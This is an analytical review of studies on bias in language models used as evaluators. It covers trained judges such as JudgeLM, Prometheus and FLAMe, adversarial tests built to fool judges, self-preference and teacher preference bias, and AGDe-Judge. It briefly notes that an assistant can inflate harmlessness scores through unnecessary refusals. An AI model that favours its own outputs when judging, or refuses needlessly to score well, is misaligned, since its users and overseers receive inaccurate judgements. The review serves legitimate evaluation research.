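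Vu and colleagues then tested FLAMe on CoBBLEr, a 2023 benchmark of six biases. Lower scores are better.

| Bias | What the test looks for | Random choice | GPT-4 | FLAMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Favouring an answer for its position | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Compassion | Judging differently when models' real names replace labels such as "Model A" | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Length | Favouring longer or shorter answers | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
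| Egocentric | Favouring one's own answers | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Bandwagon | Following a claim that most people prefer one answer | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Attention | Following irrelevant remarks about an answer | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

According to the paper's text, FLAMe did as well as GPT-4 or better on all six biases, but the bandwagon scores contradict this. The difference between the two models' averages comes entirely from compassion and egocentric bias. Over the other four biases, both models average 0.07.

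The egocentric scores are hard to interpret. FLAMe wrote none of the answers in the test, so it is unclear what its score of 0.38 measures, and GPT-4 may have preferred its own answers partly because they were better. The average is also a poor measure of an evaluator's usefulness, since random choice scores slightly better than GPT-4.

The comparison cannot show that human labels made FLAMe less biased. GPT-4 is a general-purpose model that was only prompted, and its scores come from the original 2023 study, while FLAMe received the questions in the format of its own training data. Llama-2-70B, also prompted in that study, averaged 0.19, so a model can score well below GPT-4 without being trained as an evaluator. The most useful comparison would be with PaLM-2-24B before its training as an evaluator. Vu and colleagues found that this training raised the model's accuracy on RewardBench from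 62.9% to 86.0%, but they did not test the untrained version for bias.

### Four trained evaluators on LLMBar

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* tested JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus on one another's test sets and on new material. On their own test sets, two of the four performed about as well as GPT-4 or better, although the paper claims that all four perform about as well. JudgeLM had an accuracy of 82.4% against GPT-4's 84.2%, and Prometheus beat GPT-4, as it had in Kim and colleagues' own test. Both test sets use GPT-4's labels as the correct answers. On test sets with human labels, PandaLM scored 69.0% against GPT-4's 75.8%, and Auto-J scored 53.6% against 56.9%.

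LLMBar, a harder test, pairs an answer that follows the instruction with one that does not. In its four adversarial sets, the wrong answer looks better because it is longer, more fluent or more polished. The wrong answers in Neighbor respond to a similar question, and those in GPTInst respond to a question that GPT-4 altered. GPT-4 wrote the deliberately flawed answers in GPTOut, and people wrote the wrong answers in Manual.

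| Test set | JudgeLM-7B | PandaLM-7B | Auto-J-13B | Prometheus-7B | DeBERTa, a small classifier | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 62.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 53.0% | 62.0% | 93.5% |
| Neighbor | 23.1% | 16.5% | 20.9% | 22.4% | 26.9% | 64.2% |
| GPTInst | 26.1% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 17.4% | 42.4% | 76.6% |
| GPTOut | 46.8% | 42.6% | 46.8% | 27.7% | 55.3% | 76.6% |
| Manual | 28.3% | 26.1% | 23.9% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 75.0% |

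All four trained evaluators fell below 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing, on every adversarial set. Accuracy as low as 20% means that the wrong answer's polish led them to prefer it. Prometheus scores each answer separately on a five-point scale, so ties may explain some of its errors.

### The claim that fine-tuning produces a narrow classifier

The same paper argues that fine-tuning on one evaluation task turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier", one that has learned little beyond sorting its training examples. The researchers tested this by training three models on each evaluator's data. These were a Vicuna model that wrote its verdict as text, the same model with a new output layer for classification, and DeBERTa, which is about one twentieth of the size. On JudgeLM's test set they scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. Their verdicts matched one another much more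 closely (F1 scores of 83 to 85) than they matched GPT-4's (64 to 65).

This similarity is weak evidence for the claim, because three models that learn the same labels well should agree whether they rely on surface cues or on an understanding of the answers.

The evaluators' behaviour outside their usual format is stronger evidence. When JudgeLM scored single answers on Prometheus's test, its correlation with the reference scores was only about 0.4. Adding worked examples to JudgeLM's prompt reduced its accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%. JudgeLM and PandaLM both kept to their old output format when told to reason before giving a verdict. Auto-J was no better at spotting factual errors with a prompt about them than with its ordinary prompt.

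These evaluators had lost much of their ability to follow new instructions, but an evaluator can be inflexible without being biased. For example, a narrow classifier that had learned to check whether an answer follows the instruction would do well on LLMBar.

### Whether the labels are to blame

The LLMBar results don't include the base models before evaluator training. These small models from 2023 may already have preferred polished answers, so the low scores could come from the base models, the fine-tuning or the labels.

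Two details suggest that the training data contributed. DeBERTa does not generate long, fluent answers, yet after training on evaluation data it still scored below 50% on three of the four adversarial sets. However, it beat the larger evaluators on all four, by 16 points on GPTInst, and the researchers suggest that learning to write fluent text adds to a model's preference for it. Auto-J's results also show that human checks on the verdicts are not enough. Every pairwise verdict in its training data matched a human label, but it did no better on the adversarial sets than JudgeLM, whose labels were not checked this way.

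RewardBench allows a rough comparison between human and distilled labels. Vu and colleagues report results for several models on its "Chat Hard" category, which takes most of its pairs from LLMBar.

| Model | Labels used in training as an evaluator | Accuracy on Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2-24B | None | 61.2% |
| FLAMe, trained from PaLM-2-24B | Human | 66.2% |
| FLAMe-RM, with 50 more training steps | Human | 75.7% |
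| Mixtral-8×7B | None | 64.0% |
| Prometheus 2, trained from Mixtral | GPT-4 | 47.1% |
| GPT-4 | None | 74.3% |

The FLAMe models, trained on human labels, scored higher than their base model, while Prometheus 2, trained on distilled labels, scored 17 points lower than its base model. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to make an evaluator worse on such pairs. But FLAMe was trained on 102 varied tasks, along with ordinary instructions meant to preserve its general abilities, while Prometheus 2 was trained on a narrower set. FLAMe's advantage may come from the variety of its tasks rather than from the human labels.

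Some of a student model's biases may not come from its teacher. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, told evaluators that 90% of people preferred the worse of two answers. Prometheus 2 picked the better answer only 1.4% of the time, compared with 65.6% for Llama-3.1-70B, a prompted model. GPT-4, which produced Prometheus 2's labels, had a bandwagon score of 0.00 on CoBBLEr. The two tests differ, but it seems unlikely that GPT-4's labels taught Prometheus 2 to follow majority opinion. More probably, Prometheus 2's training data contained no statements about what most people preferred, so it did not learn that they were irrelevant.

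### Twelve biases in trained and prompted evaluators

The benchmark in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* covers twelve biases, including length, position, flattery, false citations, attractive formatting and the writer's stated race or gender. For biases of style, a language model rewrote pairs from a human-labelled dataset so that the worse answer had the tempting feature and the better one lacked it. The benchmark measures the share of right verdicts that an evaluator loses:

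$$\text{bias rate} = \frac{\text{verdicts that go from right to wrong}}{\text{verdicts that were right before the change}}.$$

| Evaluator | Training as an evaluator | Right before the change | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 83.9% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 71.2% | 31.6% |
| Selene-1-Mini | From Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 23.9% |
| JudgeLM-7B | From Vicuna | 53.4% | 31.6% |
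| Auto-J-13B | From Llama 2 | 65.6% | 38.5% |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | From Mistral | 66.1% | 42.4% |

The paper suggests that current fine-tuning practices may encourage evaluators to rely on superficial features. The results support this less than they appear to, because most of the trained evaluators come from older and weaker base models than the prompted ones. Selene-1-Mini has a bias rate about eight points lower than the untrained Llama model with the same base.

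The bias rate also includes some ordinary inconsistency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, and a pull towards the tempting feature would not explain the 291. For Auto-J the counts were 1,149 and 201, so a much larger share of its changes went from right to wrong.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested newer models in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and three trained evaluators scored single answers before and after a model added features such as padding or false references. Almost all the altered answers scored lower on average. Padding, for example, lowered GPT-4o's average score from 9.12 to 8.78 out of 10. This is weak evidence that these models resist such features, because Gao and colleagues had selected answers that GPT-4o already scored at 9 or 10, which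 left little room for an increase.

They also trained chatbots on either the clean or the altered answers and had two evaluators, GPT-4o and JudgeLM, score them. At all three training set sizes, GPT-4o gave higher scores to the chatbots trained on clean answers, while JudgeLM gave slightly higher scores to the chatbots trained on altered answers. GPT-4o had helped to select the clean answers, so its scores are not an independent check on JudgeLM's.

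### Reasons from different teachers

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* also tested whether a teacher's written reasons reduce bias. The researchers had GPT-4o write wrong answers with a tempting feature, such as a confident tone, and added these to the training pairs. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in two stages. The model first imitated about 100 examples per type of bias, which contained either bare verdicts or a teacher's reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for matching the known label.

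| First stage | Reinforcement learning | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o's reasons | None | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o's reasons | Without the tempting wrong answers | 20.7% |
| None | With them | 12.7% |
| Verdicts only | With them | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash's reasons | With them | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1's reasons | With them | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o's reasons | With them | 10.8% |

Each rate is based on about 3,200 verdicts that were correct before the change, so differences of less than about 1.6 points could easily be sampling error. By that standard, the reasons from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 reduced bias compared with verdicts alone, while those from Gemini made no clear difference.

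Skipping the first stage gave a rate of 12.7%, which makes it a tougher baseline. Only GPT-4o's reasons clearly improved on that, by 1.9 points. GPT-4o had also written the tempting wrong answers, which may have made it unusually good at explaining what was wrong with them. Most of the reduction came from adding those answers to the training data, which lowered the rate from 20.7% to 10.8%.

Lower bias sometimes came with worse judgement. On JudgeBench, which tests correctness, the model that began with verdicts without reasons scored 45.4%. Reasons from GPT-4o raised its score to 49.7%, but those from DeepSeek-R1 lowered it to 42.3% and those from Gemini lowered it to 40.6%.

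This experiment used only model-written reasons, so it shows that reasons can help but not that distilled reasons are better than human ones. HelpSteer3, the human-labelled dataset behind the benchmark, includes human-written reasons that would have made a natural comparison.

### The Reasoning-based Bias Detector

Yang, Bao and colleagues left the evaluator unchanged and instead used a teacher's reasons to train a second model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, to check the evaluator's verdicts. The detector reads the question, the answers and the verdict, writes an analysis, and states whether the verdict looks biased. If so, the evaluator receives the analysis and judges again.

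The training data came from verdicts on pairs with known right answers, and those answers supplied the labels. A verdict counted as biased if the evaluator was right on the original pair but wrong after a change in length, order, tone or reported popularity. A teacher model supplied only the explanation for each case, and the team discarded explanations that reached the wrong conclusion, which left about 1,670.

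An 8-billion-parameter detector improved all eight evaluators in the study. Average accuracy rose by 37.2 percentage points on the length test, 9.9 on reported popularity and 8.5 on tone. On the order test, the share of pairs that evaluators got right in both orders rose by 7.2 points. Most of the gain came from the detector's reasons. On the length test, GPT-4o was right 71.6% of the time alone, 76.4% when it saw only the detector's yes or no, and 91.2% when it saw the full analysis.

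Yang and colleagues also trained a detector on the labels without reasons. In the training data for length bias, the correct answer was always the shorter one, and this detector learned to rely on that pattern. Its accuracy fell to zero on a new set in which the longer answer was always correct, while the detector trained on reasons still performed well. This is good evidence that written reasons can stop a model from learning a shortcut, but it isn't conclusive because the detector without reasons also used a classification layer instead of writing text.

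The detector may be less reliable in ordinary use than in tests. In a test where half the verdicts were biased, it caught 78% of the biased ones, and 84% of its warnings were correct, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 14% of the unbiased verdicts. If only one verdict in eight were biased, fewer than half of its warnings would be correct. An evaluator can ignore a false warning, but the main reported gains come from test sets in which every item had been altered to mislead the evaluator.

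### A small model trained on human labels

*More Human, More Efficient* (Wang and Lee, 2026) provides some evidence in favour of human labels. Wang and Lee wrote 97 questions about the Singapore Prison Service and had seven small models answer each one. Experts scored every answer twice, from −2 to 2 on each of six criteria. The team kept the two sets of scores separate and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reproduce them.

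The paper measures agreement with the experts by Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The small model reached 0.58, and the best proprietary model, GPT-5-mini, reached 0.25. The abstract puts the gain at 0.23, but the paper's own results give 0.33.

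Even the smaller figure may be too high. To enlarge the dataset, Wang and Lee made copies of the examples with the instructions reworded or the parts reordered. They did this before splitting the data into training and test sets, so copies of the same answer could appear in both. Versions of the model trained without these copies avoid most of this problem. The best one reached 0.44, still 0.19 above GPT-5-mini.

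This remaining gain does not show that human labels are less biased than distilled ones, because the small model had seen how these experts used the scale, while the proprietary models had only prompts. Alpha also falls when a model scores every answer a point too low, even if it ranks the answers perfectly, so some of the gap could come from stricter scoring. Wang and Lee did not test for any specific bias. Training the same small model on GPT-5-mini's scores for the same answers would show how much the human labels contributed.

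### Human and AI feedback with the same base model

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, came much closer to a controlled test of label source. They took existing pairs of summaries and pairs of chatbot answers, each with a human preference label, and had Google's PaLM 2 Large label them too. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, both starting from the smallest PaLM 2 model. They then used each reward model to train an assistant, and people compared the results.

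| Human evaluation | Assistant from human labels | Assistant from AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answer preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the assistant trained with AI labels to the one trained with human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness, so neither source of labels had a clear advantage on these tasks. The AI labels did better only on harmlessness, which fits the evidence that human ratings of harm are erratic and tend to be permissive. However, an assistant can also raise its harmless rate by refusing more often, and that rate does not penalize unnecessary refusals.

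The study changed the format of the labels along with their source. The human label was a single choice, whereas the AI label was a probability, averaged over both orders of the answers to reduce position bias. Any effects of source and format could therefore add up or cancel out in these results.

Reward models with different biases can also produce assistants that people like equally, for example if one overvalues length and the other flattery. Both assistants in the study wrote longer answers than the starting model, and both still beat it after Lee and colleagues corrected for length. The people comparing the assistants may have shared some of the biases in the human labels, in which case the comparison would not have revealed those biases.

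Other comparisons of reward models are less controlled or test something else. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), a reward model trained only on AI labels beat open reward models by more than 6.3 points on average in tests of human preference, but these models differed in much more than their labels. In the same paper, combining the AI labels with public preference data raised accuracy by 3.1 points when each AI label was one overall score and by 4.2 points when it consisted of separate scores for different qualities. *Codifying the Judge* kept the base model and pairs fixed and found a four-point difference between labels from programs and labels from GPT-4, which suggests that the source of the labels can matter, although neither source was human.

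### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured the biases of evaluators while changing only who supplied the labels. MultiPref, with its four human votes per pair, would be a suitable starting point. Researchers could train the same base model on four versions of its labels:

| | Single choice | Average of four judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Human | One person's vote | Share of the four votes |
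| Teacher | One verdict | Share of four verdicts, two in each order |

Let $b_{s,f}$ be the bias rate of an evaluator trained on labels from source $s$ (human $H$ or teacher $T$) in format $f$ (single choice 1 or average 2). The effect of switching from human to teacher labels is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(b_{T,1} - b_{H,1}) + (b_{T,2} - b_{H,2})\big].$$

If the two differences in brackets are unequal, the effect of the source depends on the format. Comparing the columns of the same four results, instead of the rows, gives the effect of averaging.

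The tests should include the untrained base model and use pairs with a known right answer, with features such as length and tone added separately. If bias rates are around 12%, detecting a three-point difference with 80% probability requires about 1,800 initially correct verdicts per evaluator. The researchers would also need several training runs for each version of the labels, because results can vary between runs. They would need several teachers too, since GPT-4o and Gemini differed by more than three points in the experiment on reasons.

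Measuring the same biases in the training labels would show whether each evaluator learned a bias from its labels or already had it. An evaluator that favours long answers after training on labels that don't favour them probably got that bias from its base model, and changing the labeller would not remove it.

Another version of the experiment could spend the same amount on each source instead of collecting the same number of labels from each. At the prices Chang and colleagues paid, one human judgement costs as much as nearly 3,000 from GPT-5, so labels from a teacher model could give better results for the same money even if they gave worse results when the number of labels was equal.

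## Favouring the teacher model's own answers

An evaluator can be biased by features of an answer, such as its length or tone, but it can also favour one model's answers. If it was trained on distilled labels, that model is most likely to be the teacher.

Three biases can result when a developer uses the same teacher model to train both an evaluator and a chatbot assistant. The developer trains the evaluator on the teacher's judgements of pairs of answers, and the assistant on thousands of answers the teacher wrote.

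| Which model judges | Whose answers it rates above their merit | Name of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher | Its own | Self-preference |
| The evaluator trained on the teacher's judgements | The teacher's | Teacher preference bias |
| The teacher, or a model related to it | Those of the assistant trained on the teacher's text | Preference leakage |

Suppose the teacher wrote pasta answer B, the long one with the useless olive oil. The teacher shows self-preference if it picks B over A because B resembles its usual writing. The trained evaluator shows teacher preference bias if it has learned to pick B for the same reason. Preference leakage occurs if the assistant now writes in B's style and the teacher rates the assistant's answers too highly.

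### Why a high win rate proves nothing

A teacher that picks its own answers over a rival's 70% of the time may be biased, or it may write better answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, express the probability that a model picks its own answer as

$$P = \sigma(\delta + b),$$

where $\delta$ is the true difference in quality between the two answers, $b$ is the model's bias towards its own, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A model with better answers and no bias ($\delta = 0.85$, $b = 0$) picks itself 70% of the time. So does a model with equally good answers and a bias ($\delta = 0$, $b = 0.85$).

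Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the win rate that an unbiased judge would give, $\sigma(\delta)$. The difference is zero for the first model and 20 points for the second. In place of an unbiased judge, they use the combined verdicts of three other language models, which agreed with people on 74 of 100 pairs. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while the three models picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. If anything, then, Qwen underrated its own answers, even though it chose them more than half the time.

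Subtraction works poorly when one model is much better than the other. With $\delta = 3$, a bias of 0.85 raises the win rate only from 95% to 98%, so a strong model compared with a weak one seems almost unbiased even if its bias is large.

Questions with known answers do not need a substitute judge. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. The researchers then looked at the pairs in which only one answer was correct. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B was correct about 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it in 86% of cases.

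These two figures are compatible because the model was seldom wrong. If a model's answer is correct in 95 of 100 such pairs, and it picks its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five, then 96% of its choices of its own answer are correct, although it misses four of its five mistakes. The rarity of mistakes also explains an apparent conflict between the two papers about model size. *Beyond the Surface* found much less bias in larger models, with a gap of 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. That measure covers all pairs, and larger models give fewer bad answers that they could wrongly prefer. In the pairs that a model got wrong, larger models tended to favour their own answers more.

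Even a preference for one's own wrong answers may not be self-preference. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the model's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If $s$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer being better, then the self-preference on that question is

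$$\Delta s = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer}).$$

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong solutions an average probability of 54% and other models' wrong solutions about 34%, so only 20 points are self-preference. This estimate is based on just 20 problems. Seven of the eleven models tested on MATH500 showed no excess. Over 37,448 comparisons on several tasks, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The excess was larger on some other tests, such as MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, where 23 of Llama-3.3-70B's 65 points of measured self-preference exceeded the control.

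A teacher model that overrates wrong answers to hard questions, whichever model wrote them, will produce inaccurate labels. But these labels won't train a student to favour the teacher's answers in particular, unless the teacher wrote many more of the answers in the training pairs than any other model did.

### Self-preference in current models

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight answered 620 clinical questions from US physicians, and each then ranked the eight answers without knowing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was about 0.6 places.

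The table shows four of the models. The average places follow from the published win rates and rank differences.

| Model | Rival answers it ranked below its own | Average place it gave its own answer | Average place from the other seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 |

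Claude Opus 5 has the highest win rate but a much smaller rank difference than the two GPT models, because the other models also ranked its answers highly. Its one-place advantage may come from the other models' bias rather than its own. If Opus wrote the best answer every time and each of the other models ranked its own answer first, they would place Opus second, while Opus would be right to place itself first. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers near the bottom, but still slightly higher than the other models did.

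Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the true ranking is unknown. But some of the preference must be undeserved whatever the ranking. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the eight models' true win rates must average 50%. The models gave themselves win rates averaging 65%. The extra 15 points are therefore mistakes in the models' own favour, although some may come from weaker models' general inability to recognise a better answer.

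Hiding the authors' names does not prevent this. On a subset of 200 questions, the average difference was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. The models seem to respond to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it uses.

The preference also extends to related models. Models from the same company placed their company's two answers 1.27 places higher than models from other companies did. That figure includes each model's view of its own answer, and Ansari and colleagues say that their analysis cannot separate the two effects. A rough separation is possible if the paper weighted all models and answers equally. Let $X$ be a model's favour towards its own answer and $Y$ its favour towards its sibling's, both measured against models from other companies. Then

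$$\frac{X + Y}{2} = 1.27 \quad\text{and}\quad X - \frac{Y}{7} = 1.22,$$

because one of the seven other models in the main measure is the sibling. This gives about 1.4 places for a model's own answer and 1.2 for its sibling's. So most of what looks like self-preference here may be a taste that models from one company share.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for evaluators, uses a stricter control that subtracts both the preference in human labels and the excess preference of six unrelated evaluators. Most pairs in which the evaluator and the answering model are the same, or from the same family, still show a positive bias.

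### GPT-4's labels and GPT-4's answers

Self-preference in a teacher could affect every evaluator trained on its judgements. Liu and colleagues, whose notation for evaluators appeared earlier, were the first to name this problem and test it. They consider pairs in which the teacher wrote one answer and an unrelated model wrote the other, and define teacher preference bias as

$$P(y_s = y_{tg}) \gg P(y_{gt} = y_{tg}).$$

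Here $y_s$ is the trained evaluator's verdict, $y_{gt}$ is the correct verdict, and $y_{tg}$ marks which of the two answers the teacher wrote. If the teacher's answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs and the evaluator picks it in 80, the gap is 20 points. The definition sets no threshold for "much greater". It also doesn't depend on why the evaluator picks the teacher's answers, so an evaluator that favours all long answers would meet it if the teacher's answers happened to be long.

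Comparing two teachers helps to separate these explanations. Liu and colleagues trained the open model Mistral-7B on either GPT-4's or GPT-3.5's judgements of the same answer pairs. They did this once with about 3,400 pairs from Auto-J's data and once with 2,000 from the Preference Collection, the GPT-4-labelled data used to train Prometheus 2. If training on GPT-4's labels creates a preference for GPT-4's answers, the evaluator trained on them should favour those answers more than the one trained on GPT-3.5's labels.

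The main test of bias was OffsetBias, a 2024 dataset of deceptive answers. Liu and colleagues kept the pairs in which GPT-4 wrote the worse answer, under instructions to go off topic, include factual errors or leave something out, and another model wrote the better one. Accuracy is therefore the share of pairs in which the evaluator rejects GPT-4's answer, and guessing would score 50%.

Mistral-7B scored 32.2% before training. With Auto-J's pairs, its score fell to 26.9% after training on GPT-3.5's judgements and to 18.2% after training on GPT-4's. But training on GPT-4's judgements also raised its accuracy on all six ordinary tests by 5 to 18 points, so a developer who looked only at those tests would have seen a clear improvement.

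About five points of the fall also occurred with GPT-3.5's labels, so that part is not specific to GPT-4 as a teacher. The remaining 8.7 points are the evidence for teacher preference bias. On the Preference Collection, the corresponding difference was 6.1 points, and the evaluator trained on GPT-3.5's labels scored 31.4%, close to the untrained model's score.

### Verdicts or written feedback

Each training example contains a verdict and written feedback, and either could be the source of the bias. To isolate the effect of the feedback, Liu and colleagues kept only the examples in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had picked the same answer. The two evaluators, one trained on each model's output, therefore learned from the same answer pairs and verdicts but different feedback.

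| Training set | Examples used | OffsetBias, GPT-3.5 as teacher | OffsetBias, GPT-4 as teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J pairs | All | 26.9% | 18.2% | 8.7 points |
| Auto-J pairs | Identical verdicts only | 23.0% | 18.0% | 5.0 points |
| Preference Collection | All | 31.4% | 25.3% | 6.1 points |
| Preference Collection | Identical verdicts only | 32.0% | 24.7% | 7.3 points |

With identical verdicts, a difference remains in both training sets, which is good evidence that the feedback matters. The evidence that the verdicts also contribute is weak in this experiment. Liu and colleagues conclude that both contribute because the gap is smaller with identical verdicts, but it shrinks only for the Auto-J pairs. For those pairs, the evaluator trained on GPT-4's judgements hardly changed, and the gap narrowed because the other evaluator got worse. On the Preference Collection,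 the gap grew slightly.

The Auto-J pairs also suggest that the feedback is responsible. All their verdicts matched human labels and only the reasons came from GPT-4 alone, yet the evaluator trained on these pairs scored 18.2%. However, some verdicts may have matched because people and GPT-4 favoured the same superficial features.

In the examples Liu and colleagues examined, GPT-4 praised informativeness, citations and depth, which are common in its own answers. The evaluator trained on this feedback then praised vivid and knowledgeable answers that had missed the topic. Newer teachers still differ in how they explain the same verdict. *RubricRM* (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna 400 image comparisons with fixed human verdicts and had each model write criteria to support them. The overlap between two teachers' criteria averaged 0.534, where 1 would be complete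 overlap. A teacher therefore still has considerable influence over the explanation when the verdict is fixed, although this result doesn't show that any of the teachers favours its own images.

### Is it really favour towards the teacher?

Liu and colleagues attribute the bias to GPT-4's self-preference. They cite earlier work such as *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which included self-preference among twelve biases and tested for it by having models score single answers. But GPT-4's self-preference disappeared on news summaries when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control. GPT-4 supported its own inferior summaries about 20 points less than those of other models. Judging news summaries is a different task from judging chatbot answers, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that GPT-4 generally favours itself.

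GPT-4 may instead reward detail and a knowledgeable tone in anyone's answers. A student model that learned this preference would favour GPT-4's answers because they have more of both, and would equally favour answers from another model that wrote the same way. OffsetBias can't distinguish the two explanations, because GPT-4 wrote all the wrong answers that Liu and colleagues used.

LLMBar, the adversarial test from the last section, is a rough check for this bias. JudgeLM and Auto-J, which learned from GPT-4's judgements, did much worse on the set of flawed answers written by people than on the set written by GPT-4, although prompted GPT-4 did about equally well on both. So these evaluators can be fooled at least as easily by deceptive answers that GPT-4 did not write. A better test would give evaluators deceptive answers from several models, matched for length and style, and check whether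 the teacher's answers fooled them more often.

The experiment was also limited to one base model and small training sets, and both teachers are now old. The deceptive answers are unlike the ones an evaluator usually sees, which is one reason even the untrained model did worse than guessing. But Liu and colleagues also tested for bias on ordinary MT-Bench pairs, comparing how often the evaluator and people chose GPT-4's answer, and again report a lean towards GPT-4. They trained no evaluator entirely on human labels, so the results show that GPT-4's judgements make this problem worse than GPT-3.5's do, but not that human judgements would avoid it.

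### AGDe-Judge

Liu and colleagues' remedy, AGDe-Judge, is a three-stage method that uses a second language model to correct the teacher's judgements before training. The second model is meant to be cheap, reasonably good at judging and free of any special preference for the teacher's answers. They tried GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B.

The first stage filters the verdicts. The second model judges the same pairs as the teacher, and 1,000 of the pairs on which they agree become training data for a third model, Llama-2-7B. Its training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable. The change in those probabilities then provides a check on each of the teacher's verdicts:

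$$t = \log\frac{M_i(r_y \mid q)}{M_{\text{ref}}(r_y \mid q)} - \log\frac{M_i(r_{1-y} \mid q)}{M_{\text{ref}}(r_{1-y} \mid q)}.$$

In this formula, $M_{\text{ref}}$ is the Llama model before DPO and $M_i$ is the same model afterwards. The answer the teacher picked is $r_y$, and the one it rejected is $r_{1-y}$. If DPO raised the log-probability of $r_y$ by 4 and lowered that of $r_{1-y}$ by 3, the margin $t$ is 7. If it raised both by 4, the margin is 0, because DPO did not increase the model's preference for the teacher's choice. Liu and colleagues kept examples with a margin above 5.

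In the second stage, the second model lists the serious flaws in the two answers without seeing the teacher's feedback. It then rewrites that feedback around those flaws. In the pasta case, a paragraph praising B's five detailed tips might now begin with the fact that the oil is useless. The third stage fine-tunes Mistral-7B on the remaining verdicts and the rewritten feedback.

The table compares the results with those of training on one model's unfiltered judgements. All the evaluators used the Auto-J pairs. The last column averages the published scores on six ordinary tests.

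| Source of the training judgements | OffsetBias | Six ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 32.2% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4 | 18.2% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.9% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 75.0% |
| AGDe-Judge with GPT-3.5 as second model | 39.1% | 77.1% |
| AGDe-Judge with Qwen2.5-7B as second model | 37.3% | 77.1% |

AGDe-Judge more than doubled accuracy on OffsetBias compared with training on GPT-4's raw judgements. It also raised accuracy on five of the six ordinary tests, but lowered it by between one and two points on the sixth, RewardBench. With GPT-3.5 as the second model, the method also did far better than training on GPT-3.5's judgements alone. But with Qwen2.5-7B, simply replacing the teacher gave nearly all of the improvement on OffsetBias. Training on Qwen's raw judgements gave 36.0%, only 1.3 points less than the full method. A developer using Qwen would therefore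 be paying for GPT-4 and running two extra stages mainly to gain about two points on ordinary tests.

Liu and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 as the second model to test the two corrections separately.

| Corrections | OffsetBias | Six ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 74.4% |
| Filtering verdicts only | 27.4% | 75.6% |
| Rewriting feedback only | 33.5% | 75.0% |
| Both | 39.1% | 77.1% |

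Rewriting the feedback helped more than filtering on OffsetBias, which again suggests that GPT-4's explanations cause much of the problem. Filtering also helped, so the verdicts may matter more than the identical-verdict test implied, although discarding examples also removes their feedback. OffsetBias accuracy also varied with the rewriting instructions. It was 27.1% when the second model merged its own feedback with the teacher's, 32.0% when it only rephrased the teacher's feedback, and 39.1% when it looked for serious flaws first.

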